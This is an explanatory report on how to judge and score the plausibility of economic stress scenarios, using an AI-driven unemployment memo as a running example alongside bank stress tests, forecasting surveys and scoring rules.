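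Breuer and colleagues prove that an author who cares about only one variable can make a scenario as plausible as possible by setting the others to their expected values given that one. The author of an AI scenario can't always do this, because an unusual pairing of high productivity and high unemployment may be the point of the scenario.

"At least as unusual" covers combinations in every direction, including pleasant ones such as very low unemployment. The chance also depends on the number of variables, because each one adds another way for a combination to be unusual. A squared distance of 13 has a chance of 0.15% with two variables but 11% with eight. A published squared distance is therefore hard to interpret unless the author says how many variables were used.

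### Searching for the worst plausible loss

When Breuer and colleagues search for the most harmful plausible scenario, they limit the distance instead of the probability, because a probability limit makes the result depend on the number of variables. In one of their examples, two managers hold the same bonds and set the same probability limit, but one describes interest rates with 150 variables and the other with 310. The second manager's worst loss is 1.4 times as large.

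One study tested a search for worst-case scenarios on €1 million of loans to fairly risky borrowers, who owed either euros or Swiss francs. It started with a hand-picked scenario, a 3% fall in GDP, which was 5.42 standard deviations from average in its model. It then searched for the worst combination of economic conditions at the same distance.

| Loans | Expected profit | Profit if GDP falls 3% | Profit in the worst case |
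|---|---|---|---|
| In euros | €16,000 | €14,249 | €13,291 |
| In Swiss francs | €16,001 | €15,950 | −€98,101 |

A severe recession barely affected the franc loans, but a rise in the franc would have ruined them, because the borrowers would have owed far more in euros. A bank that tested only recessions would have missed this risk. In January 2015 the franc did rise by well over 10% against the euro in a single day.

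The choice of limit matters as much as the search, because a low limit can point a bank toward the wrong danger. With a limit of 2, the worst case for the franc loans was a slightly weaker franc, which reduced the bank's income. With a limit of 4, it was a much stronger franc and a loss of €26,084. About a third of that loss came from variables moving together and didn't appear when each one moved alone.

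### Working backward from a failure

A reverse stress test starts with a failure and looks for the most plausible events that would cause it. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) defines it as a search for the most probable scenario that pushes a bank's capital below a set level. The paper also collects scenarios that are nearly as probable, since these may involve quite different events.

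Suppose a bank loses $100 million for each standard deviation that unemployment is above its average, and $200 million for each standard deviation that house prices are below theirs. The bank fails if it loses $700 million. High unemployment and low house prices tend to go together, with a correlation of 0.5. The bank would fail in all three scenarios below.

| Unemployment above average | House prices below average | Squared distance | Plausibility relative to the first row |
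|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 7 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 9.3 | 31% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 16.3 | 1% |

The first row is the most plausible way for the bank to fail. It also answers Breuer and colleagues' question for this bank, since $700 million is the worst loss within a squared distance of 7. The last row resembles the Citrini memo, with a terrible labor market and a modest fall in house prices. If past correlations hold, a bank worried about losing $700 million should prepare for the first scenario before the third.

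The last column shows a score that Cohort, Corbetta and Laachir (2021) proposed for clearing houses in *Analytical scores for stress scenarios*. The score is a scenario's probability density (how likely values close to it are) divided by that of the most plausible scenario with the same loss. In one of their tests on bond portfolios, a newly added scenario caused a loss 2.2 times as large as the old one and was about 19 times as plausible, which shows that hand-picked scenarios can be both too mild and too far-fetched. Cohort and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove a scenario sound, although a low score is a reason to reject it. For example, the most plausible way to lose $700 million may still be very unlikely.

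In a 2026 reverse stress test, the European Central Bank required 110 banks to each design a geopolitical crisis that would lower their main capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points, according to ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*. That is somewhat more than the typical fall of 2.25 to 2.5 points in years when banking sectors in the EU lost capital. About a quarter of the banks included a conflict in the Middle East. The ECB asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, not the most likely one, so the test was looser than Hurlin and colleagues' definition.

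Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose the 3 points. ECB Banking Supervision notes that a bank needing statistically implausible shocks could be very safe, or could have models that aren't sensitive enough to shocks. Someone who finds that only implausibly large AI job losses would empty an unemployment fund should likewise check the model before concluding that the fund is safe.

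The same approach works for the flow equation. In the 2008 crisis, the share of workers losing their jobs each month rose by roughly half, and the share of unemployed people finding work fell by well over a third. In a reverse test that starts from 10.2% unemployment, this record would make a mixture of the two more plausible than a wave of layoffs alone or a hiring freeze alone.

### Are the Federal Reserve's scenarios plausible?

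The Federal Reserve describes its scenarios as severe but plausible. Gavell, Kulasekaran and Kritzman (*Severe but plausible*, 2022) objected that the Fed had offered no way to measure plausibility, and applied the Mahalanobis distance to the scenarios it wrote during the pandemic. They found that under conventional statistical assumptions, including a normal distribution, the scenarios were "not even remotely plausible".

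They then tried two remedies. The first changed the scenarios as little as possible until they became marginally plausible under a normal distribution. The second kept the scenarios but replaced the normal distribution with one based on historical data, which made the scenarios look more plausible. Adding the pandemic to that data made them look more plausible still.

The second remedy seems better, because the Federal Reserve's scenarios usually resemble the 2008 crisis, and a method that rules out something close to a recent event probably has the wrong distribution. But the effect of adding the pandemic to the data is also a little worrying, because a measure whose results change after each disaster would have been least useful just before one.

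Federal Reserve staff have since published their own check, *Evaluating Empirical Regularities in Variable Comovement in Stress Test Scenarios* (Afanasyeva, Bassett and colleagues, 2025). They averaged the severely adverse scenarios from 2014 to 2025 and compared the result with the 13 quarters from mid-2008. The unemployment paths were very close, but share prices fell by about 50% in the average scenario and 40% in the crisis.

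To avoid relying on a single crisis, they also estimated how five variables respond to a financial shock in stressful periods between 1971 and 2019. After a jump of about 4 percentage points in companies' extra borrowing costs, unemployment peaked at about 10.3%, close to its peak in the scenarios. Commercial property prices fell by about 20%, compared with 35% in the average scenario, but the larger fall was within the model's wide margin of error.

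This is good evidence that the parts of the scenarios fit together once a financial crisis has begun, but it doesn't show how likely such a crisis is, because Afanasyeva and colleagues chose the size of the shock to match 2008. It also hasn't settled the dispute over whether the scenarios are plausible. Six trade associations called key elements of the proposed 2026 scenario "implausible", according to FindKnowDo's *Associations Ask Fed to Recalibrate "Overly Severe" 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*.

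### The ECB's divergence metric

The Mahalanobis distance compares one set of values with an average. But a scenario is a path over several years, and a bad third quarter is less surprising after a bad second one. Figueres and colleagues at the ECB therefore use a model that predicts each quarter from earlier ones. The model has eight variables for each euro area country, including GDP, unemployment, interest rates and house prices. Economists call the difference between a quarter's values and the model's prediction a shock.

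The model needs worse shocks to reproduce an adverse scenario than to reproduce the baseline. The divergence metric measures how different the two sets of shocks are, from 0.5 for no difference to 1 for an extreme difference. At 0.9, the scenario's shocks differ from the baseline shocks as much as a coin that lands heads 90% of the time differs from a fair coin. A higher value means a less plausible scenario, but the value is not the scenario's probability.

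Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer (2026), in *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs*, give the formula for converting the difference into a coin:

q = ½ × [1 + √(1 − e^(−2D/n))]

Here q is the metric, n is the number of shocks, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If only the shocks' averages change, D is half the sum of the squared changes, measured in standard deviations. With eight variables and 12 periods, there are 96 shocks. If one of them is 10 standard deviations worse than usual and the others are normal, D is 50 and q is 0.90.

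The last column of the table converts the ECB's results differently, by spreading the bad luck evenly. It is only a rough guide because the ECB's own calculation is more complicated.

| EU scenario | Divergence metric | Equivalent if all 96 shocks were equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.81 | 0.7 standard deviations worse each |
| 2021 | Slightly higher than in 2020 | Slightly worse than in 2020 |
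| 2023 | About 0.93 | 1.2 standard deviations worse each |
| 2025 | About 0.90 | 1.0 standard deviation worse each |

The 2025 scenario is about as unusual as three years in which every variable is one standard deviation worse than expected in every period. Figueres and colleagues think these values are reasonable for a stress test and treat 0.8 as a sensible minimum. They cite earlier researchers who judged a scenario with a value of 0.83 unlikely but not completely implausible.

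Figueres and colleagues don't give a maximum value for a plausible scenario, and the metric can't provide one because they treat a high value as a sign of both severity and low plausibility. A supervisor who wants a severe but plausible scenario still has to decide at what value a severe scenario becomes implausible.

The result also depends on what the scenario says caused the events. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer took a severe path for oil prices after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 and used a model of the US economy to find shocks that could produce it. When they allowed any mixture of shocks, D was 11.2. When the whole path had to come from a disruption to oil supply, D was 45.7, and the first oil shock had to be about 6 standard deviations. The mixture was more plausible because oil prices have often risen in booms, but the scenario didn't describe a boom.

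Much the same would apply to Citrini Research's 10.2% unemployment rate. Modest shocks from AI, a financial crisis and high interest rates could together produce that rate, but a scenario that attributes all of it to AI needs a much larger shock from one source. A plausibility score based only on the unemployment path would therefore overstate the plausibility of the memo's scenario.

Scores from different models aren't comparable either, because q depends on the number of shocks as well as on D. The oil scenario with the 6-standard-deviation shock has a q of 0.65, compared with the ECB's 0.90, but its model spreads D over 940 shocks. The same D spread over 96 shocks would give a q of 0.89.

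### What if AI changes the correlations?

All these methods assume that variables will keep moving together roughly as they have before. AI might change that, just as it might weaken Okun's law. If software replaces workers, unemployment and output per worker could rise together, and a correlation of −0.4 might become +0.4. A very low plausibility score could then mean either that a scenario is not credible or that it accurately describes an economy that no longer works as it did.

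In the earlier example, productivity growth is 2 standard deviations above average and unemployment is 3 above. If an economist thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has changed the correlation between them from −0.4 to +0.4, the combination is about 31 times as likely as it would be if the old correlation were certain. If the combination then occurred, the economist should become about 97% sure that the correlation had changed.

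Almost all of the scenario's plausibility therefore comes from the 10%, which old data can't supply. The historical score is still useful, because a low score shows an author which relation has to break for the scenario to happen, and a reader can then ask for evidence that it is breaking. Without this check, an author could excuse any bizarre set of numbers by declaring a new era.

The relation between productivity and unemployment was also less stable than the example assumes, even before AI. US output per hour grew by more than 3% a year in 2009 and 2010, while unemployment was above 9%, because firms had cut staff faster than output. Those two years would have looked more unusual against a correlation estimated from data ending in 2007 than against one estimated from data that included them.

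### Fat tails and altered correlations

One reply is to use a distribution with fatter tails, in which extreme events are more common. Under a normal distribution, the 3% fall in GDP that Breuer and colleagues chose would happen about once in 30 million years, but GDP fell by more than that in both Austria and the euro area in 2009.

The distance itself doesn't have to change. As *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019) points out, it also works for distributions such as Student's t, which looks like a bell curve with fatter tails. In the version with four degrees of freedom, which has very fat tails, the chance for two variables is

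chance = 1 / (1 + squared distance/2)²

| Correlation | Normal distribution | Student's t, four degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.0025% | 0.74% |
| 0 | 0.15% | 1.8% |
| +0.4 | 0.76% | 2.9% |

In the first row, fat tails alone raise the chance from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 134. They also make the correlation matter less, since the first and last rows differ by a factor of four instead of 300. But fat tails make every extreme combination more plausible, whether or not it is sensible. They leave the order of the scenarios unchanged, so the objection that AI could make some combinations more natural than others still stands.

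Another reply is to change the correlations. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) describes how to estimate them from only the 5% of past observations closest to the scenario. That works for daily share prices, where 20 years of data leave about 250 observations. But 300 quarters of unemployment data would leave only 15, mostly from the same few recessions.

An analyst can also choose new correlations without estimating them. *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* (2018) treats the correlations as uncertain and searches for the most harmful set within a plausible range, much as Breuer and colleagues do with the variables. The analyst again has to set that range, usually from how much correlations have moved in the past. *Notes on Correlation Stress Tests* (2025) doubts that a universal measure of plausibility is possible, because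 the answer depends on which variables the analyst picks.

Newer methods can generate scenarios more severe than any in the data. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026), for example, does this with a model of how variables behave in bad times. This would help with a larger version of the 2008 financial crisis, but probably less with AI-driven disruption, since the model would still be based on recessions with other causes.

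Reporting the score under several assumptions is the most honest approach. In the table above, the chance of the same scenario ranges from 0.0025% to 2.9% across the six cells, more than a thousandfold. If each published only one figure, an author could use the bottom right to call the scenario a reasonable risk, and a critic could use the top left to call it absurd. The full table shows that they disagree about fat tails and about whether AI has reversed a correlation. Data from past crises can help with the first question, but answering the second requires evidence about AI, much of which comes from expert judgment for now.

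## Judging plausibility when history offers no precedent

When a scenario's cause has never occurred, a reader can still break the scenario into steps, estimate the chance of each, and compare the result with expert forecasts and the most similar historical cases.

### Six steps to a crash

The chance of a whole story is the chance of its first step, times the chance of its second step if the first has happened, and so on:

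P(story) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step 6, given steps 1 to 5)

Citrini Research's memo divides fairly naturally into six steps.

| Step | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. By 2027, AI can do much of the work in offices cheaply | Progress slows, or checking AI's work stays expensive |
| 2. Firms use it to cut jobs | They adopt it slowly, or produce more with the same staff |
| 3. Displaced workers don't find comparable jobs | New kinds of work appear, as they have before |
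| 4. Lost pay leads to a recession | Owners, AI suppliers and customers spend enough to make up for it |
| 5. Loan defaults force insurers to sell, and markets crash | Insurers can hold on to their loans |
| 6. The government does nothing effective before June 2028 | Congress sends out money, as it did in 2008 and 2020 |

If a scenario has six steps and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.7⁶, or about 12%. At 80% per step, the chance is about 26%. Each step would need a chance of about 89% for the whole scenario to be as likely as not.

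The steps shouldn't all be assigned the same probability, and one unlikely step can make the whole scenario unlikely. The evidence for forced sales by insurers is weak. If that step is given a 10% probability and the others stay at 70%, the probability of the whole scenario drops from 12% to under 2%.

People often multiply the chances they would give each step on its own, which makes a story look too unlikely if its steps share a cause. Suppose a story has six steps, and there is an even chance that AI turns out to be extremely capable. Each step has a 90% chance if it does and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Taken alone, each step has a 70% chance, so multiplying the six chances gives 12%. But the correct figure is half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.5⁶, or 27%. The chance of each step, given that the earlier ones happened, rises from 70% for the first to 88% for the last, because each step that happens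 is further evidence that AI is extremely capable.

A critic can also make any scenario look absurd by splitting it into enough steps. If each of twelve steps has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all of them happen is about 1.4%. But when a 70% step is split into two equally likely steps, each should get about 84%, which is easy to forget.

Even a correct probability for the memo's story understates the chance of 10% unemployment, because unemployment can reach that level in other ways, such as an ordinary financial crisis. Suppose the story has a 12% chance, and there is a 5% chance of 10% unemployment if the story doesn't happen. The total chance of 10% unemployment is then 12% plus 5% of the remaining 88%, or about 16%. If the story has only a 2% chance, the total is about 7%, and most of it comes from other causes. A state preparing its unemployment fund should care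 about the total, while an investor in life insurers might care more about the exact story.

### Why detail misleads

Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable, but it often makes it more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, and had been deeply concerned with social justice as a student. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

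Professional forecasters make the same kind of mistake. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. No individual forecaster gave contradictory answers, because each saw only one question. But the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the combination seem over three times as likely.

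The error is more common when one event seems to explain the other. In another test, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, the figure fell to 29%.

Some psychologists suspect that people understand the word "probable" differently from statisticians. That may explain part of the result, but Tversky and Kahneman found a similar error in a betting game that never used the word. Students could win $25 if the sequence of colors they chose came up in repeated rolls of a die. Of those playing for real money, 65% picked a sequence that matched another option but added one extra roll, which could only reduce their chance of winning.

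The Citrini memo is full of specific details, including Zendesk's $5 billion loan and ServiceNow's slowing growth. They make the crash easier to picture, but each one makes the exact story less likely. A reader can avoid overrating the story by first estimating the chance of unemployment above 10% from any cause, then the chance of the memo's version, which can't be higher. People also make this error much less often when they think in counts. A reader can imagine 100 possible versions of June 2028, estimate how many have unemployment above 10%, and then estimate in how many of those life insurers set off a crash.

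Imagining more futures can make probability estimates worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy (described in a post about his book, Econlib 2006). Their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterward the average expert gave Canada's possible futures a total of 158%. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Open-minded specialists in the subject did worst, while more dogmatic experts avoided the mistake by dismissing the odd possibilities.

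Someone who has just read several AI scenarios is in much the same position as Tetlock's experts, whose probabilities added up to 158%. The simplest safeguard is to list outcomes that don't overlap, include one for "something else", and assign probabilities that total 100%. Dividing each of the original probabilities by 1.58 would also correct the total, but it would leave the bias toward the most vivid scenarios.

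### The scenario planners' reply

Many scenario planners would say that they write stories to widen people's thinking, not to predict. Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues argue in *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy* (2017) that nobody can give precise probabilities in turbulent conditions, so planners should look for scenarios that are plausible, challenging and useful. Shell, the oil company that helped make the method popular in the 1970s, also objected to probabilities because they require a complete list of outcomes, and no list can include futures that nobody has imagined.

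Scenarios can be useful without probabilities. About 25 managers at the engine maker Rolls-Royce helped develop three scenarios for 2040. The company then rejected investment proposals that didn't consider how the investment would fare in each scenario.

Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, describe a case in which assigning probabilities might have done harm. In 2006, leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected scenarios that included a large role for private companies, partly because many of them thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. Private spacecraft now carry astronauts to the International Space Station. If those leaders had estimated the probability of commercial human spaceflight, their estimate would presumably have been low and given them another reason to ignore the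 idea. But this is a single case judged in hindsight, and planners have surely also spent time on futures that never came.

Asking people for "plausible" outcomes instead of "probable" ones may not widen their thinking. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people gave extreme values for outcomes related to the coronavirus or the British housing market. Those asked for "plausible" values gave much the same answers as those asked for "probable" ones, while those asked for "surprising" values gave more extreme answers. Someone writing an AI scenario could ask for "surprising" outcomes when looking for possibilities, although a more extreme answer is not necessarily better.

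Some planners avoid the problem by treating all scenarios as equally likely. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) contrasts this approach with the case for using probabilities. Treating Barr's three paths as equally likely would give his "jobless boom" a one-in-three chance. Adding a fourth path would lower that to one in four, even though nothing about the economy had changed. The opposing view is that planners can use probabilities if they present them as judgments that include assumptions and imagination, not as projections of past trends.

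The plausibility and probability camps may disagree less than they seem to. Ramirez and Selin (2014) argue in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* that planners should stop treating the two as an either/or choice. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a proposal from the research organization RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus, combines scenarios with crowd forecasts. Scenarios help people imagine sudden changes but don't show which future is more likely. Crowd forecasts give probabilities, but only for narrow questions.

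Whether a scenario needs a probability depends on the decision. If a plan works well in every scenario, planners can choose it without estimating probabilities. But suppose a state could spend $100 million now to prevent $2 billion of damage in an AI jobs crisis. The spending is worthwhile on average if the chance of a crisis is above 5%, so the state has to judge whether it is, even if it never names a number. A rough range is often enough, because 10% and 30% lead to the same decision here.

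### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked several groups how AI would affect the US economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They answered between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026.

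Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do in 2030 and gave the probability that each would fit best:

- **Slow progress.** AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress.** It can handle almost all of those that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid progress.** It surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory.

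An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The instructions also specified that the descriptions covered what AI could do, not how widely firms would use it.

The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average and moderate progress 47%. The other groups gave similar combined chances of moderate or rapid progress, at 62% among AI experts, 55% among superforecasters and 59% among the public. The table shows the economists' median forecasts for 2050. Labor force participation is the share of adults who are working or looking for work.

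| | Typical official or private forecast | Economists' forecast | If AI progress is rapid | 80% range if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 1.7% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1% to 7% |
| Labor force participation | 62.2% | 58% | 55% | 45.5% to 61% |

Even if AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects growth like that of the US in the 1990s, far below the 15% a year in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. In the rapid case, the economists attribute about half of the fall in labor force participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

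The Forecasting Research Institute also mentions a forecast of 6% unemployment, apparently for the rapid case. This is well below Citrini's 10.2% but implies a similar level of employment, because the economists also expect participation to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 if progress is rapid. With 6% of the labor force unemployed, 55.6% of adults would have jobs. In Citrini's scenario, 56.2% would have jobs if participation stayed at 62.6%. The economists' rapid case therefore has slightly fewer people in work, although some of those without jobs would have retired and the economy would still be growing. This calculation is rough because it combines two medians.

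Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run outcome mainly because they expect different economic effects from highly capable AI, not because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. With the three descriptions of AI progress, a forecaster can separate these disagreements. For example, a forecaster can calculate the chance of 10% unemployment by 2030 by multiplying the chance of each kind of progress by the chance of 10% unemployment if it happens, then adding the results. The survey didn't ask how likely 10% unemployment would be under each kind of progress, so those numbers are invented below.

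| AI progress | Economists' probability | Assumed chance of 10% unemployment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Moderate | 47% | 5% | 2.4% |
| Rapid | 14% | 20% | 2.8% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **6.3%** |

Doubling the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 28%, and lowering the probability of slow progress by the same amount, raises the total probability of 10% unemployment to 8.7%. Leaving the probability of rapid progress at 14% but assuming that it brings a 50% chance of 10% unemployment raises the total to 10.5%. Evidence on what firms do with very capable AI could therefore matter more than another forecast of when it will arrive.

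The forecasts of AI progress may also be out of date, since the survey closed before most of the AI models of 2026 came out. Such forecasts can change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a large survey of AI experts whose median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before. Their date for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. A forecast that shifts by 48 years from one survey to the next is a weak basis for a precise probability. The 69-year gap between the two milestones also suggests that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

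The forecasts of AI's economic effects have probably held up better, but nobody has a track record of predicting such effects. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events whose outcomes were soon known. Forecasts also vary more within each group than between groups, so quoting one group's median hides most of the disagreement.

### Comparisons with past technologies

Several economists in the survey were cautious because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, even after they were in wide use. Such precedents are a reasonable starting point for estimating how fast firms will adopt AI and cut jobs, but it is easy to choose one that gives the desired answer. A pessimist can cite the horses and mules on American farms and in cities, whose numbers fell from over 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. An optimist can cite US bank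 tellers, who were more numerous in 2010 than in 1980 despite the spread of cash machines. A fair comparison starts with a list of similar technologies, drawn up before anyone looks at what happened to the workers.

It also measures the losses against the whole workforce. An occupation can disappear quickly without much effect on national unemployment if few people work in it. The table compares some of the largest declines with the estimates of AI job losses worked out earlier. The historical figures are approximate.

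| Episode | Fall in these jobs | Yearly loss as a share of all jobs at the start |
|---|---|---|
| British handloom weavers, 1820–1850 | Over 80% | 0.1% |
| US farm workers, 1940–1970 | Over 60% | 0.4% |
| US factory workers, 2000–2010 | A third | 0.4% |
| US office workers, middle estimate to June 2028 | 5% | 1.5% |
| US office workers, high estimate to June 2028 | 36% | 11% |

Power looms nearly wiped out the weavers' trade, but they removed far fewer jobs each year, relative to the workforce, than tractors and other machines did on American farms. Factory work declined as fast as farm work, but imports from China caused part of that decline, so technology alone removed factory jobs more slowly. Even the middle estimate of job losses from AI is more than three times the rate on farms or in factories.

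Jobs sometimes disappeared much faster locally than nationally. American telephone companies replaced operators with dial equipment one city at a time, often overnight. Most of a city's operators could lose their jobs at once. The national change took decades, and just over half of the telephones in the main network had dial service by 1940. Ten years after a city's switch, its former operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to have lower-paid jobs or no job. Younger women, who might once have become operators, mostly found other work.

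AI can reach every city at once, so the whole country could experience something like what a single city did. But the younger women found other jobs partly because the new equipment didn't affect most local employers. If AI reduced hiring in many kinds of office work at the same time, young people would have fewer other jobs to move into.

How quickly a technology seems to spread also depends on the starting date. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply half of the power in American factories until about 1920. Electricity spread very slowly if measured from 1882, but much faster if measured from when factory owners began to redesign their buildings around it. Someone who measures AI's spread from 2022, when office workers first tried chatbots, should compare that stage with the first electric lights in factories, not with the redesigned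 factories of the 1920s.

An author who assumes that AI will displace people faster than any of these technologies should explain which of the old delays AI avoids. Firms can adopt software without waiting for a new building or for an engineer to visit each city, but they still have to reorganize their work around it.

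## Rules for scoring a scenario against later data

Readers should update the probability they give a scenario as data arrive. Scoring every figure in the Citrini memo as a forecast would be unfair, but a reader can check how closely the economy is following the memo's path. To keep the check fair, the scorer should write its rules before looking at the data.

### Listing and sorting the claims

The scorer first copies out every dated claim, meaning a statement that gives a measurable quantity, a value and a time. The exact words matter because critics often attack claims that nobody made. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller, used a computer model to show how economic growth might end in collapse. Some critics later dismissed it for predicting collapse before 2000, but Herrington notes in *Update to limits to growth* that the turning points in all its graphs come after 2000.

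The claims then go into four groups, because a mismatch means something different in each.

| Kind of claim | Example from the Citrini memo | What a mismatch would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Starting condition | The labor share was 56% in 2024 | The author began with wrong facts |
| Driver | A developer with a coding agent can copy the core of a business software product in weeks | The cause is weaker or slower than the author assumed |
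| Causal link | A 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4% | The economy doesn't react as the author described |
| Outcome | Job openings fall below 5.5 million by October 2026 | The economy has left the path, for whatever reason |

The scorer should give no credit for foresight for a starting condition that was already true on publication day. A causal link can be tested only after its cause occurs. If white-collar employment never falls by 2%, the scorer should record the claim about how that fall affects spending as untested, rather than as a hit or a miss.

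### Sources, tolerances and due dates

For each claim, the scorer names the data source and the date the claim applies to. Many official figures are revised after publication, so the scorer must also choose between the first release and the latest revision. First releases suit the Citrini memo because it describes the news as people in the story read it. The methods behind a long data series can also change. Herrington wanted to compare a model's measure of human welfare with a United Nations index, but the UN had revised the index since the modelers matched the two. Herrington multiplied the new series by 1.106 so that it matched the model's value for 2000. This adjustment is reasonable, but the choice of year can affect which scenario fits best, so the rules should specify that year.

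Scorers can easily set a tolerance too loosely if they base it on the predicted level, so it is safer to base it on the predicted change. Suppose unemployment rises from 4.4% to 5.4% in a scenario. If the scorer accepts any figure within 20% of 5.4%, the range is 4.3% to 6.5%, and the claim passes even if unemployment doesn't move. If the scorer instead allows an error of a third of the one-point rise, the range is 5.1% to 5.7%.

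A claim can be wrong in direction, size or timing. In the table's scenario, unemployment rises from 4% to 6% in one year.

| Actual rate after one year | After two years | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 3.7% | Wrong direction |
| 5% | 5% | Right direction, half the size |
| 5% | 6% | Right size, a year late |

If only half of a predicted rise has happened after one year, the scorer can't yet tell whether the rise has stopped or is continuing at half the predicted speed. The scorer therefore needs a second due date and should leave the verdict open until then.

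The last rule is to score the scenario alongside an alternative, the simplest being no change. If unemployment starts at 4%, a scenario puts it at 6% and it reaches 4.8%, the scenario got the direction right, but assuming no change would have been closer. Rival scenarios are a harder test, although most of the AI scenarios have too few numbers to be scored on anything except direction.

### Scores for forecasts with probabilities

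Some rivals do come with probabilities, such as the price of the Kalshi contract. The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance that unemployment will reach 10% scores 0.01 if it doesn't and 0.81 if it does. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so scorers average over many questions.

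The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The table shows the expected scores for three possible reports by a forecaster who believes the chance is 10%. The last column uses a simpler score, the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain gap |
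|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.34 |

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If they are scored instead on the absolute difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), they do best by calling any event they think is less than 50% likely impossible. This is dangerous when forecasting a crash, because it rewards them for dismissing a risk they believe is real.

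Some forecasts give a whole range of values with a probability for each. The continuous ranked probability score handles these. As Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain, it adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

score = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the result is z or less, y is the actual result, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual result was z or less and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives unemployment a 60% chance of being 4%, a 30% chance of 5% and a 10% chance of 6%. If unemployment turns out to be 6%, the forecaster gave a 60% chance that it would be below 5% and a 90% chance that it would be below 6%, so the score is 0.6² + 0.9² = 1.17.

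| Actual unemployment | Score for the range | Score for a flat "4%" |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.17 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 1 |
| 6% | 1.17 | 2 |

When a forecast is a single number, this score is the distance between the forecast and the actual value. It can therefore compare a forecaster who gives a range with one who gives a single number.

### Likelihood ratios

None of the published AI scenarios has a probability, so these scores can't grade them directly. A scorer can still ask how much more probable the data are under one scenario than under a rival:

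likelihood ratio = chance of the data under the scenario / chance of the data under the rival

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A single figure that fits a scenario poorly should lower a reader's confidence in it but not rule it out. Suppose a reader gives a scenario a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. If new data are half as probable under the scenario as under its rival, the odds halve to 1 to 38, a chance of about 2.6%.

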